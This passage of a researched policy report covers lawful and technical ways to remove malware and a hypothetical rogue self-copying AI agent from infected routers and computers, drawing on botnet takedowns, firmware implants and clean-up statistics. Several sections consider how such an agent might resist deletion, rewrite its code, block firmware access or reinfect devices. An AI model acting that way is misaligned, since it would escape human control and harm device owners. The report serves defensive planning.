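
Malware counts as damage because it impairs the integrity of the device. The government must also show probable cause to believe that the devices hold evidence of a crime or are tools for committing one. In the KV case, the FBI reasoned that it could have lawfully seized the routers themselves because hackers were using them to commit crimes. Deleting the malware was a milder form of seizure that left owners with working routers.

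A warrant normally lasts 14 days, so the FBI had to keep renewing its authority to remove PlugX. Judges often let agents act at any hour because the FBI doesn't control when a botnet is active.

The first condition could be a problem with a rogue AI agent, because the offense requires somebody who knowingly sends harmful code or intentionally breaks into a computer. Early in an outbreak, investigators would have good reason to suspect a human, and a judge would probably grant the warrant. A renewal might be harder to justify if later evidence suggested that the agent had acted alone.

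Congress has considered allowing civil injunctions against hacking that damages at least 100 computers in a year, even without fraud or wiretapping. The bill, the International Cybercrime Prevention Act, would have closed the gap in the injunction statutes, but it relied on the same offense and so would not have resolved the question of intent.

Rule 41(b)(6)(B) refers to information "within or outside that district" and doesn't mention foreign countries, and the Justice Department has been cautious about seeking warrants for devices abroad. The Justice Department (2021) confined the Exchange warrant to servers in the United States, and its *Affidavit* (2023) for Qakbot covered only infected computers in the United States. Yet the department announced that Qakbot's uninstaller had gone to computers in the United States "and elsewhere". The American warrant did not authorize the uninstaller's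 use abroad, but foreign police may have, since six other countries took part in the operation.

### Consent, late notice and damage

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon tried to block the new rule in 2016 because a single warrant could let the government hack a very large number of computers, including those of crime victims. The Exchange operation was a later example, in which the FBI changed privately owned servers without telling the owners or getting their consent, as TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* pointed out.

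The government replies that courts have long allowed searches of innocent people's property when that property holds evidence of a crime. It can also argue that getting every owner's consent is impractical, and the Coreflood case supports this. There the FBI uninstalled the malware only with written consent. By June 2011 it had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands on behalf of 24 consenting victims, according to Krebs on Security (2011), although Coreflood had infected hundreds of thousands of computers. Those victims were organizations that the FBI could identify from public records, and getting a signature from every household with an infected router would be much slower.

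Courts have tried to protect privacy by limiting what investigators may do. In the KV operation, the court let the FBI collect addresses and other connection details but not the contents of anyone's communications. A 2017 warrant against the Kelihos botnet, attached to *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41* (Peterson, 2017), also forbade any action that would block a victim's internet access. These limits are meaningful, but the public can't fully check how investigators apply them. The government blacked out parts of the KV affidavits that describe the method, and no one represents the device owners when a judge considers the application.

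Searching a router for every kind of malware would require the FBI to examine much more of the owner's data. The FBI avoided that intrusion by removing only KV, but this could leave other infections in place, and an owner who received the notice might wrongly assume that the router was clean.

Owners may also learn about an operation late. In the KV case, the FBI asked to delay notice by up to 60 days, and the government announced the operation 56 days after the first warrant. For PlugX, the gap between warrant and announcement was about five months, from August 2024 to January 2025, according to The Record. The FBI explains the delays by saying that hackers who learned of an operation could destroy evidence or change their malware.

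That is a good reason for secrecy before and during a removal, but a weaker one for the weeks after December 8, when the KV hackers were already trying to recover their routers and had evidently noticed that something was wrong. The delay also mattered more to owners of KV-infected routers than to most, because their protection could disappear at the next power cut and only a new router would solve the problem. When the notice did go out, it often reached owners only if their internet provider agreed to forward it.

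The other major concern is that a command might break a device. None of the 24 Coreflood victims reported any harm, and the FBI tested its later commands on the affected models. This record is encouraging, but most of it comes from the agency that ran the operations. It is also less informative for home routers than for company computers, because a person whose router failed would probably replace it without suspecting the FBI. The risk would be greater on medical equipment or untested devices.

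### Removal powers in other countries

France led the PlugX clean-up outside the United States and invited other countries to join. Sekoia knew that sending commands to computers around the world could be illegal, so it proposed a "sovereign disinfection process", in which national authorities would decide whether to clean computers in their own territory. Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* reports that the worm had caused about 2.5 million unique infections in more than 170 countries.

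French police began the operation on July 18, 2024, and planned to clean about 3,000 systems in France and notify the victims, according to CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief* (2024). In a week, Sekoia built a website where officials from other countries could log in, see how many infections their country had, and choose which networks to clean. When an infected computer on one of those networks contacted the server, the server sent it the removal code.

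Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data about infected networks and 22 expressed interest in active removal, but only ten went ahead. The server sent the removal code 59,475 times to 5,539 addresses. Those addresses are a tiny fraction of the 2.5 million, although that figure probably counts many computers more than once. About 15 countries had over 80 percent of the infections, so the right ten could have covered most of them.

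The campaign also could not reach every copy of the malware. This version of PlugX spread through USB drives, and Sekoia developed a second method that could clean a drive while it was plugged into an infected computer. The server could not reach unplugged drives, and Security Affairs notes that the worm could not be fully eradicated.

Since 2019, the Computer Crime Act III has explicitly allowed Dutch police to enter computers secretly. They need an order from a prosecutor and approval from an investigating judge. For serious offenses they can also make data on the computer inaccessible, which lets them disable malware. In 2010, before this law, Dutch police took over the servers of the Bredolab botnet and used them to show infected users a warning. A warning lets the owner decide what to do, but it requires a screen, which routers and most cameras don't have.

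Japan's approach is broader. In May 2025 its parliament passed two active cyber defense laws that let police enter and disable computers involved in a serious attack before the damage occurs. The Self-Defense Forces can also act in the most serious cases. An independent commission must normally approve the action beforehand, but in an emergency police can inform it afterward. Japan plans to have the whole system running by 2027.

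The Japanese laws might work better against a rogue AI agent than Rule 41 does, because they are meant to prevent harm and don't depend on finding a person who committed an offense. They also make mistakes more likely, because police may have to act before they fully understand what a computer is doing. When the computer is outside Japan, the police must consult the foreign minister, which makes the government consider the diplomatic consequences but doesn't secure the other country's permission.

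### A device in a country that refuses

Suppose an infected router is in a country whose government won't take part in a clean-up and won't allow anyone else to do it. The router's owner can still restart, reset or replace it. The local internet provider can probably restrict the connection under its contract or local law. The manufacturer may be able to send an update through its normal update system, if it has one and the owner has agreed to updates. Any of them might have to stop if the government ordered it.

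Police have no clear right to remove malware from devices in another country. An American warrant protects FBI agents under American law, but it doesn't make their actions legal abroad, where sending the same removal command could count as hacking. Under international law, a state generally may not enforce its laws in another state's territory without consent. Governments disagree about how this applies to small changes made remotely. Britain, for example, doesn't accept that every unauthorized intrusion into a computer abroad violates a separate rule of sovereignty. This disagreement might weaken diplomatic objections, but it wouldn't give police clear authority to act.

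In the Emotet operation, police affected devices abroad without contacting them first, by changing files only on servers in their own countries. The Justice Department emphasized in its affidavit that foreign agents, not the FBI, had replaced the file. This distinction may help under domestic law, because each force worked on servers it could lawfully control. It would matter little to a country that objected, since foreign police had still changed software on computers in its territory.

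No government appears to have seriously challenged these operations for removing malware from computers in its territory. The malware was plainly criminal or hostile, and the removal apparently did little harm. A government might respond differently if the command came from a rival power, or if the devices included telecommunications or military equipment. Most countries never joined the PlugX clean-up, so waiting for each government's permission would have left computers in most of the world infected.

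### What an AI agent might not offer

These methods would probably work best on the simplest parts of an AI agent. Defenders might be able to remove a small relay program from a router much as the FBI removed KV, but the model using it could then try to reinfect the router, as the KV hackers did.

Most of the operations depended on malware that accepted commands or files from whoever controlled its server. Coreflood didn't check who had sent a command. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) noted that many newer botnets did. For those, defenders may need the operator's digital keys as well as the server. An AI agent that carries its own model may have no removal command. It might understand a written instruction to delete itself, but defenders couldn't rely on it to comply.

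Operation Masquerade is a more useful precedent in this respect because the FBI changed the routers' own settings. That approach doesn't depend on how the malicious program responds, but it does require access to the device. An agent that controlled the firmware could block that access, just as the criminals behind AVrecon disabled updates on some routers.

The FBI could also be fairly confident in its tests because the malware was uniform. If a command worked on one KV router, it was likely to work on another of the same model. Even small differences between copies create extra work. Each Exchange web shell had its own name and location, so the FBI had to specify the exact file for each deletion. If copies of an agent rewrote their own code, as the Toronto worm sometimes did, a successful test on one would be weaker evidence that the command would work on the others, and the FBI would find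 it harder to assure a judge that the command was safe.

None of the malware in these operations is known to have resisted removal on the device itself. The KV hackers reacted from outside, and their program on the router did nothing to stop the deletion. A program on a router that serves only as a relay probably wouldn't resist either. On a larger computer running the model, however, the agent might notice an attempted removal and respond before it finished.

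An agent with copies on many machines could also learn from the first removals. The FBI repeated its commands over two weeks in the KV case and over several months for PlugX, which worked because the malware stayed the same. If an agent could change its code, defenders would have a strong reason to remove as many copies as possible at once. That would leave less time to test the removal on each device model, and these tests are the government's main response to concerns about damaging devices.

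## Infections that survive a restart, a reset or an update

The owner of an infected device can usually restart it, reset it or update it. A restart clears the working memory. A factory reset deletes settings and added files, then starts the device from the installed firmware, which it doesn't usually rewrite. An update replaces the firmware but normally keeps settings such as the Wi-Fi password, so that the owner doesn't have to enter them again.

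Each remedy therefore misses some of the places where malicious code can sit. The table is a rough guide, since devices differ and some malware is in several places at once.

| Where the code sits | Restart | Factory reset | Ordinary update | Surest remedy | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Usually clears it | Clears it | Usually clears it, because the device restarts | Cutting the power | Owner |
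| Stored files | No | Usually | Sometimes | Reset, then update | Owner |
| Settings | No | Usually | No | Reset, then update and new passwords | Owner |
| Software installed at the factory | No | No | Only if the maker's image is clean | Clean firmware or a new device | Maker, sometimes a skilled owner |
| Boot process | No | No | Only if the maker has built in a repair | Rewriting the chip or a new device | Maker or technician |
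| Firmware of a separate component | No | No | Rarely | Rewriting or replacing the component | Specialist |

### Working memory and stored files

VPNFilter, router malware first publicly reported in May 2018, kept a small first-stage program in storage. This program fetched a second and third stage that ran only in memory. Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported that the first stage survived a reboot, which was unusual for router malware at the time. Early estimates put the number of infected devices at more than 500,000.

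According to Trend Micro's *Reboot Your Routers*, investigators learned what a restart did by recording the traffic of an infected router volunteered by its owner. The restart removed the malware's later stages, and the first stage then tried to download them again. The FBI seized a domain the malware used for these downloads and asked owners everywhere to restart their routers.

Telling people to restart their routers was reasonable emergency advice, because anyone can unplug a router and a restart removed the later stages, which did the damage. But the first stage survived. A Talos researcher warned in Dark Reading's *Talos* that the attackers had another way to reach a router with only the first stage left, and that they "can absolutely come back and take control". A full clean-up required a factory reset.

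Many owners of routers infected with VPNFilter evidently never reset them. Two years later, Trend Micro described leftover first-stage infections and observed that rival criminals sometimes seemed to be among the few people removing the malware. They were presumably making room for their own.

### Settings that outlive an update

In March 2025 GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy devices to record attacks, noticed three odd web requests aimed at its imitation ASUS routers. Attackers were switching on the routers' built-in remote login feature, adding their own key and turning off logging. A scan for malicious files would have found nothing, because the attackers installed no malware and created the backdoor only by changing the settings of legitimate functions.

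SecurityWeek reported that the backdoor on ASUS routers survived patches and restarts because the routers kept its settings in permanent memory. Censys, which scans the internet, counted 4,504 ASUS devices with signs of the compromise on May 28, 2025.

CSA Singapore's official alert, *Ongoing Botnet Campaign Targeting ASUS Routers* (2025), advised owners to upgrade to the latest version as soon as possible. Upgrading alone would have fixed the flaw but left the backdoor in place. According to CyberInsider, the complete remedy is a factory reset together with the update and new passwords. Owners can do all of this at home without special equipment.

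In a similar case in November 2026, attackers abused GL.iNet's cloud management service to put malware on customers' routers and KVMs, which are devices for controlling a computer remotely. GL.iNet fixed the vulnerability, but ThreatRoundup's *GL.iNet’s Cloud Became a Backdoor Into Routers and KVMs* (2026) notes that this did not clean the devices. Researchers said the company's recommended check missed most infections and advised owners to reinstall the firmware without keeping their settings.

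GL.iNet had also been cleaning devices itself. Owners had found connections that gave somebody full control of their routers and assumed these were the attackers'. According to ThreatRoundup's *GL.iNet* (2026), the company admitted on December 4 that it had opened some of them itself, over a period of just under 18 hours, to investigate and repair the routers. Researchers say the company used the same flaw as the attackers. GL.iNet apologized for not telling customers sooner.

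A manufacturer that can reach its devices remotely can evidently start repairs within a day, far faster than owners could act one by one. But an owner who finds an unexplained connection can't tell whether it is a repair or a second break-in, so secret repairs make it harder to confirm that a device is clean.

### Devices infected before sale

A factory reset does not remove malicious code that shipped in the firmware, because the reset returns the device to the state in which it left the factory.

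The BADBOX 2.0 botnet included devices of this kind. The FBI warned in June 2025 that criminals either installed the malware before purchase or delivered it through apps that the owner had to download during set-up, usually from unofficial stores. Resetting the device may well remove a malicious app, at least until the owner installs it again, but removing malware from the firmware requires a clean image from somebody else. For unbranded boxes there is often nobody to supply one, which is why German officials told owners of devices with the original BADBOX to disconnect them.

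The maker is not always a safe source of firmware either, as Videostrong's XCPE boxes showed. A dispute from August 2026 is less clear. Jacob Baines of the security company VulnCheck reported that routers from the Chinese manufacturer Zbtlink shipped with a backdoor that let outsiders run commands. Zbtlink denied the allegation but stopped offering firmware downloads while it dealt with the issue, according to TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors*. During that time, owners could not get firmware from the maker to reinstall.

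Three weeks later, *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* (Baines, 2026) described a second discovery, a domain name hidden in the firmware of a router that VulnCheck had bought on Amazon from a small company in New York. The domain's owner had let it lapse, so the researchers registered it. Hundreds of routers, almost all in China, began contacting the researchers' server as soon as it was running.

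Anyone else could have registered that name and gained control of the same routers, so an implant can remain dangerous after its makers lose interest in it. Baines also traced ZBT hardware to brands in the United States, Canada, Australia, the Philippines, Germany and Russia, so a recall under one brand name would miss many related products.

### Code that runs before the operating system

On a PC, the program that starts the machine is stored in a chip on the main board. Malicious code in that chip runs before the operating system, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove it.

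ESET, a Slovak security company, says nobody had detected such an implant in a real attack on a modern PC's start-up firmware before August 2018. It then found LoJax, which it attributed to Sednit, also known as APT28. ESET's *LoJax* (2018) reported at least one successful installation and noted that the implant could survive a Windows reinstallation and a new hard drive. The remedy was to replace the motherboard or to rewrite its firmware chip with a clean image made for that exact motherboard, a job The Hacker News (2018) called very delicate. A company's technicians can do this for a few laptops, but few households could do it for a router, and a new router would usually cost less than a technician's time.

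Implants can also be placed in components that have their own processors and firmware, such as hard drives, phone modems and some network cards. In 2015 Kaspersky described a spying group it called Equation, which could rewrite the firmware in hard drives from several manufacturers. Formatting such a drive would not remove the implant, because the compromised firmware carries out the formatting. Kaspersky found the tool on very few machines, and no large botnet is known to have used anything similar.

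#### The Cisco firewalls

In September 2025 Cisco and several governments disclosed that a state-sponsored group had put a bootkit, malicious code that runs during start-up, on some of Cisco's ASA 5500-X firewalls. *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), a report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the bootkit survives reboots and firmware upgrades. The targeted models dated from 2012 and did not cryptographically verify their start-up software.

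The US order, CISA's *ED 25-03*, gave federal agencies until the end of the next day to copy the memory of every such firewall that faced the internet and submit it for analysis. Agencies had to disconnect infected devices from the network but leave them switched on, because turning them off would erase the evidence in memory. Models whose support ended by September 30 had to go offline permanently by that date, even if the analysis found nothing. Agencies that couldn't meet this requirement had to update the devices and explain their plans for retiring them.

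Cisco (2025) used a software update to remove a bootkit, although removing code this deep would normally require a technician. When any of five older firewall models started with the new software, it checked its start-up code, removed the bootkit if it was there, and restarted. Two of the five models had been out of support since August 2022. An update can therefore repair the boot process if the maker knows what to look for and is willing to write the repair. Cisco promised only to remove the bootkit that investigators had seen in this campaign. It also advised owners to reset an infected firewall and replace every password, certificate and key, because the intruders might have copied them.

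Cisco said in 2025 that it had seen no successful compromise of models with Secure Boot, its check on start-up code. By then, intruders had put another backdoor, FIRESTARTER, on a US agency's Firepower firewall. Cisco lists all Firepower models as supporting Secure Boot. In March 2026 the intruders used FIRESTARTER to get back in without exploiting the original flaws again, according to The Record's *CISA*. The firewall had been infected for about six months, and installing the September updates would not have removed the backdoor.

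CISA (2026) warned in April that the firewall implant FIRESTARTER can survive patches and reboots. Cisco says that the shutdown and restart commands do not remove it, but completely cutting the power by unplugging the device does. The company still prefers customers to reinstall all the software, because a sudden power cut can damage the disk and leave the firewall unable to start.

CISA told organizations not to unplug their firewalls unless it directed otherwise, but FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for US agencies, required providers to unplug internet-facing firewalls of the listed models within six days. Unplugging a firewall at once may remove the implant, but it also destroys evidence that could show how the intruders got in and where else they went.

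Detecting FIRESTARTER was also uncertain. Cisco published a command that reveals a suspicious process, but cautioned that the process could have another name on other devices and that a harmless process sometimes produced the same result. Investigating such ambiguous results is feasible on a single firewall but not on a million routers.

### Why Barracuda replaced appliances it had already patched

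Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is an appliance that inspects a company's incoming mail. A flaw in how it screened attachments let an attacker break in by sending an email. Attackers had been exploiting the flaw since October 2022, about seven months before Barracuda noticed. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, linked the attacks to China.

Barracuda identified the flaw on May 19, 2023. Rapid7 (2023) reports that the company sent a patch to its customers worldwide the next day and, the day after that, a script to contain the break-in. For ordinary malware, that would have been a very fast response.

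The attackers also responded quickly. According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant observed two surges of activity, one in the days after the patches and a larger one in early June, when the attackers tried to install new malware on appliances they already controlled. One of the new programs, Depthcharge, appeared as early as May 30. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Depthcharge's targets included American and foreign government bodies and technology companies.

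On June 6 Barracuda told customers to replace compromised appliances immediately, regardless of which patches they had installed. Rapid7 called the change "fairly stunning" and inferred that the malware was embedded very deep in the appliance. That may be right, but Barracuda might instead have decided that replacing the hardware was quicker and safer than working out what a skilled intruder had changed on each appliance.

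Two days after the announcement, Barracuda had not said how customers should exchange their appliances or who would pay, according to TechTarget's *Barracuda Replace vulnerable ESG devices immediately*. It later supplied replacements to affected customers free of charge. CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) repeated the advice to replace the appliances on June 15 and told customers to search for other signs of the intruders. It singled out customers who had managed the appliance with privileged company accounts, whose passwords, if stolen, would still work after the appliance was replaced.

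Barracuda (2023) marked the incident as resolved for most customers on August 3. But on August 23, the FBI called the patches "ineffective" in a notice quoted by Tenable, a security company. The FBI said it was still seeing active intrusions and considered all affected appliances compromised, and it urged owners to isolate and replace them.

Mandiant and Barracuda disagreed with the FBI about the patch. SiliconANGLE's *Mandiant warns hackers are still targeting Barracuda Email Security Gateway devices* (2023) reports that the two companies had found no evidence that attackers were still exploiting the flaw after the patch's release, but it also mentions later evidence that attackers were targeting it. Some of the intrusions the FBI saw may have relied on malware from before the patch, which would fit both accounts. But the FBI also said the appliances remained vulnerable, and the public evidence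 doesn't show whether that was true.

The disagreement made little difference to owners of compromised appliances. Mandiant was still advising them to replace the devices at the end of August, according to Tenable's *CVE-2023-2868*.

Replacement was a blunt remedy. Mandiant found that attackers had compromised about 5 percent of the appliances, and found Depthcharge on about 2.6 percent of those. Barracuda advised replacing all the compromised appliances, about 38 for every one on which investigators found Depthcharge, though other malware may also have survived on the rest. Replacing that many is sensible if a missed infection could expose a government's email and the maker knows its customers. It would be much harder to organize for television boxes whose maker nobody can identify.

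### Signed firmware, verified boot and attestation

Three related protections make deep infections harder to install or easier to detect.

A device that uses signed firmware installs an update only if the update carries a signature made with the maker's secret key. This stops an intruder from passing off altered firmware as an official update, but it doesn't necessarily stop someone who already controls the device from writing to the chip that stores the firmware by another route.

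Verified boot, which Cisco and PC makers call Secure Boot, checks a device's software every time the device starts. The first code to run is permanently fixed in the processor, so malware can't rewrite it. That code checks the next program's signature before starting it, that program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. If a check fails, the device stops or loads a clean copy. CISA said Secure Boot on the Firepower models would have detected the change that the 2025 bootkit made to the older firewalls.

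Remote attestation lets a distant server check which programs a device loaded at startup. As the device starts, it computes a fingerprint of each program it loads, and a protected part of the hardware records the fingerprints. The server sends a random number, and the device returns that number with the fingerprints, signed with a key that ordinary software on the device can't read. The random number prevents malware from replaying an old report. The server then compares the fingerprints with those of known clean firmware.

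A signed report would make it considerably easier to confirm that an infection is gone, because malware without access to the protected key could not forge one. An internet provider could then check a million routers without waiting for any of them to attack a decoy or contact a sinkhole.

All three have limits. Attestation normally covers what the device loaded at start-up, so malware that entered working memory later might not appear in the report. Altered settings, like those on the ASUS routers, may not appear either. FIRESTARTER persisted on firewalls that supported Secure Boot, so a device with verified boot can still carry an infection that survives updates. If a manufacturer signs firmware that already contains malware, it will pass every check. A flaw in the permanent code, like the one in the Nintendo Switch's chip, undermines every later check.

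Many cheap and old devices have none of these protections. Verified boot requires a suitable processor and a key that the factory sets in each unit, and the maker must guard its signing key for as long as it issues updates. Attestation also needs protected key storage, a list of approved fingerprints for every version, and someone to run the server. A company selling unbranded boxes at $55 has little reason to pay for this, since buyers can't see it. Owners can't add it later, because the chain of checks has to begin in the hardware. The Cisco models that the bootkit infected went on sale before Cisco developed its version of these protections.

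Verified boot can also hinder repair. Volunteers maintain replacement firmware for many routers that manufacturers have abandoned, but a router that accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer will reject it. If the manufacturer closes without releasing its signing key or providing a way to turn off the check, verified boot helps keep the device unpatchable.

### Why a model would not fit in a firmware chip

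The chip that holds a home router's firmware often has 16 to 128 MB of space, and the start-up chip on a PC commonly has 16 or 32 MB. The 9-billion-parameter model that Zhou and Freeman tested needs at least 4.5 GB:

4,500 MB ÷ 32 MB ≈ 141

It would fill about 141 chips of 32 MB each, and even Saxton's 768 MB model would need 24. At half a byte per parameter, an empty 32 MB chip could hold 64 million parameters, about half as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The chip already contains the device's firmware, so there would be much less room.

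A capable model would therefore have to occupy ordinary storage or memory, where a technician can find and delete it with ordinary tools. In that respect, an AI agent is easier to remove than LoJax. But deleting the model doesn't prove that the device is clean, because a means of regaining access can be much smaller than the model. Restarting a router removed the larger parts of VPNFilter but left its small first stage, and the ASUS backdoor consisted of a few settings. Defenders would need to check separately for the model and for any remaining means of access.

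No public case involves both an AI agent and a firmware implant. The self-copying agents in Palisade's study ran on ordinary servers, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no way to survive on a machine. The firmware cases can therefore show what it takes to remove malicious code from a given place, but not how likely an agent is to get there. Removal depends on the hardware and hardly at all on who put the code there.

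There are reasons to doubt that an AI agent could install deep implants on many kinds of device. State-backed groups with time and money built most of the implants described here, usually for particular products. Much of the Barracuda malware worked only on that company's email appliance, and LoJax needed PCs with weak or badly configured chip protection. A botnet of two million television boxes and routers would include hundreds of models, each of which might need separate work. An AI agent might do that work faster than people, but nobody appears to have published a test of this.

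Settings and stored files are a more immediate concern, because the ASUS and VPNFilter attackers used them to stay on thousands of home routers without changing the start-up code. Owners can clear both with a factory reset if someone contacts them and the original firmware is clean.

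## How long clean-up takes and how fast it would have to be

A factory reset would clear many infected home routers, but someone has to do it, and most owners don't know their router is infected. Researchers have measured how often owners clean a device after a warning, how long infections last when they don't, and how soon a cleaned device catches the same malware again. These measurements are all of ordinary malware, but they allow a rough estimate of how long it would take to remove the last copy of an AI agent and how quickly defenders would have to work while the agent was spreading.

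### What makes owners act

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested two kinds of warning on customers of a European internet provider who had a device infected with Mirai. They randomly assigned customers to three groups: 40 were placed in a walled garden, 40 were sent an email, and 43 received no warning for two weeks. Customers in the walled garden could reach only 41 approved domains, including webmail and online banking. Any other page led to a notice about the infection and how to remove it. Customers could release themselves from the walled garden by filling in a form about what they had done.

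The researchers also followed 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier with a less clear notice, and 62 business customers who received no warning. They counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if no sign of Mirai appeared in the next three weeks either.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walled garden, clearer notice | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
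| Walled garden, earlier notice | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, no warning | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Email made no measurable difference. Even without a warning, 74 percent of customers got rid of the infection, probably because Mirai runs only in memory, so anyone who unplugs a camera removes it without knowing. Business equipment tends to stay on, which may explain why infections there lasted longer. The walled garden therefore accounts for only the 18-point increase from 74 to 92 percent. With about 40 customers in each group, even that gain is fairly uncertain, although it was statistically significant (p = 0.036).

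A quarantine is hard to overlook. All 18 interviewed customers in the group with the clearer notice remembered receiving it, compared with 8 of 16 in the email group. Many still misunderstood it. About a third of quarantined customers reported running antivirus software on a computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. But around 40 percent also disconnected a device, which works even if the owner doesn't know what Mirai is.

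The drawback of quarantine is its cost to providers and customers. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with 3 of the 40 who got an email. At that rate, quarantining a million households would lead to about half a million calls. Some customers ran small businesses from home and lost income, and a few threatened to cancel their contracts. Providers pay for the calls and risk losing customers, while most of the benefit goes to the people the botnet would have attacked. Çetin and colleagues noted that only a fraction of providers had walled gardens, and suggested that governments might have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks.

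A second trial, with 177 customers in the Netherlands, gave similar results. Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, found that 90 percent of the quarantined customers they surveyed got rid of Mirai, compared with 23 of 45 who had received no warning. A mail server fault left only 16 people in the email group, too few for a firm conclusion. Of the 50 warned customers in the survey, 46 completed at least one of the five steps in the notice but only 12 completed all of them, and most seem to have picked the steps they could manage.

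### An infection that a restart does not remove

QSnatch, which infects QNAP storage devices, survives a restart, unlike Mirai, and blocks firmware updates. QNAP's advice for removing it includes 84 actions. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) compared three groups of a Dutch provider's customers: 228 with QSnatch, 107 with Mirai and 425 with Windows malware.

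The average QSnatch infection lasted 108 days, compared with 19 for Mirai and 36 for Windows malware. After 180 days, about 30 percent of the QSnatch infections remained, along with 10 percent of the Windows infections and none of the Mirai ones.

The provider warned these customers mainly by email, shortening QNAP's advice to nine steps, and the emails seem to have helped a good deal. Some warnings went out late, more or less at random, while the provider was changing computer systems. Nine of the customers the researchers interviewed had infections lasting 31 to 241 days, yet all nine removed QSnatch within two days of the first warning. This is consistent with the Mirai trial, because many Mirai infections disappear without a warning, whereas a QSnatch infection lasts until somebody deliberately removes it.

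Customers often needed more than one warning email. Of the 51 whose warnings the researchers could date, 24 acted on the first and 6 received between 11 and 18. One man was waiting for a free Sunday, another was abroad without remote access to the device, and others suspected a scam or rarely opened the mailbox the warnings went to. These owners were also unusually skilled, since 32 of the 57 people interviewed worked in IT. People with an infected television box would probably take longer.

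### A website where owners can check for themselves

In Japan, owners can check for infection themselves instead of waiting for a provider to contact them. *Am I Infected?* (Sasaki, Inazawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a free website that checks whether the visitor's internet address has contacted decoys or unused addresses in the past 24 hours. Between February 2022 and May 2024, 114,747 people used it, and it detected malware on 171 of their connections.

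Of the 171 people with an infection, 67 came back for a second check at least a day later, and 59 had clean devices. That is 88 percent of those who returned but only 35 percent of the 171. The other 104 may have cleaned their devices too, but there is no way to tell.

The researchers asked people why they had not fixed the problem. Of 13 users with infected devices whose clean-up they couldn't confirm, seven had not tried anything. Only one of the seven saw no need to, and the others mostly didn't know what to do or found it too difficult. Owners of vulnerable but uninfected devices gave similar answers. Among the 20 who had done nothing, six mentioned the cost of a replacement, and five of those six owned a product past its end of support, so a clearer warning would not have helped them.

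People who visit such a site are presumably more worried about security than most, so the average owner would probably do worse.

### How a cleaned device gets infected again

Removing Mirai from a device doesn't change its factory password, so other infected devices, which constantly search for targets, soon reinfect it. Çetin and colleagues measured how soon in a laboratory. They infected seven devices with Mirai and restarted them, which removed it from all seven. Once reconnected to the internet, the router was reinfected in an average of 1 minute 50 seconds, a satellite receiver in under 6 minutes and a printer in 19 minutes. Three storage units took between 14 and 48 minutes. Only the camera stayed clean for the full 48 hours, because it refused all logins for half an hour after each failed attempt.

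The six devices that caught Mirai again took an average of 21 minutes to do so. An owner who restarted such a device every day would therefore keep it clean for 21 minutes a day, or about 1.5 percent of the time. In its clearer notice, the provider therefore told customers to change the password before restarting. If nobody can change a device's password or fix its flaw, the owner can do nothing useful before restarting it.

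In real homes, however, reinfection was rare. Of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group, only five showed signs of Mirai again during five months of monitoring. Some had left the device unplugged, and resetting a router can close the opening Mirai came through. But most of the customers who had received no warning also stayed clean for at least three weeks, and the researchers have no satisfactory explanation. The laboratory result applies to a vulnerable device that anyone on the internet can reach, and many household devices don't seem to stay that exposed.

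The speed of reinfection also depends on how many infected devices are searching. If 99 percent of them disappeared and the rest searched no faster than before, the average time to reinfection in the laboratory would rise from 21 minutes to about 35 hours. Cleaning one device achieves very little while the others keep searching, but cleaning most of them in the same week gives each owner more time to fix the underlying flaw.

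### Conficker after six years

Conficker is a Windows worm whose domain names defenders blocked in 2009. Its operators abandoned it, so later changes in the number of infected machines mostly reflect how fast owners cleaned or replaced their computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analyzed more than five years of sinkhole records from 62 countries and found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the worm appeared.

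In the median country, Conficker infections fell by about 0.9 percent a week, or 37 percent a year. They fell by about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and more than 50 percent in the fastest. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, which suggests that its remaining victims seldom replaced their computers.

Several countries had set up national clean-up programs by then. Germany's program identified infected customers, had their providers warn them, and offered free removal tools and a call center. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in countries with such programs (p = 0.54). But the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, because only a handful of the 62 countries had a program, and much of Germany's response to Conficker took place before its center opened.

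Providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer did any harm. The researchers think that was a mistake, because in late 2014 about 15 percent of the IP addresses in the sinkhole for Gameover Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole. Providers could be tempted to ignore an AI agent too after a successful sinkhole operation, since a router with an idle relay program on it causes no complaints.

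Unlicensed software made a clearer difference than the national programs. After allowing for differences in technological development, countries with high rates of unlicensed software had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable computer at the worm's peak as countries with low rates. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, so the researchers concluded that automatic updates and clean-up tools are among the strongest measures available. Many embedded devices have no automatic updates or clean-up tools.

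### Waiting for the last device

Suppose that an agent has stopped spreading, and that owners, providers and police together remove it from each infected device at a constant rate *g*. When *k* infected devices are left, the next removal comes after 1/(*kg*) days on average. Adding up these waits from *N* devices down to one gives the average time until the last is clean:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*) / *g* ≈ (ln *N* + 0.577) / *g*

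If half the infections disappear every 30 days, the removal rate *g* is 0.693/30, or 0.0231 a day. The expected time until the last of a million infected devices is clean is (ln 1,000,000 + 0.577)/*g*, or about 620 days. With a half-life of one year, the expected time is about 21 years.

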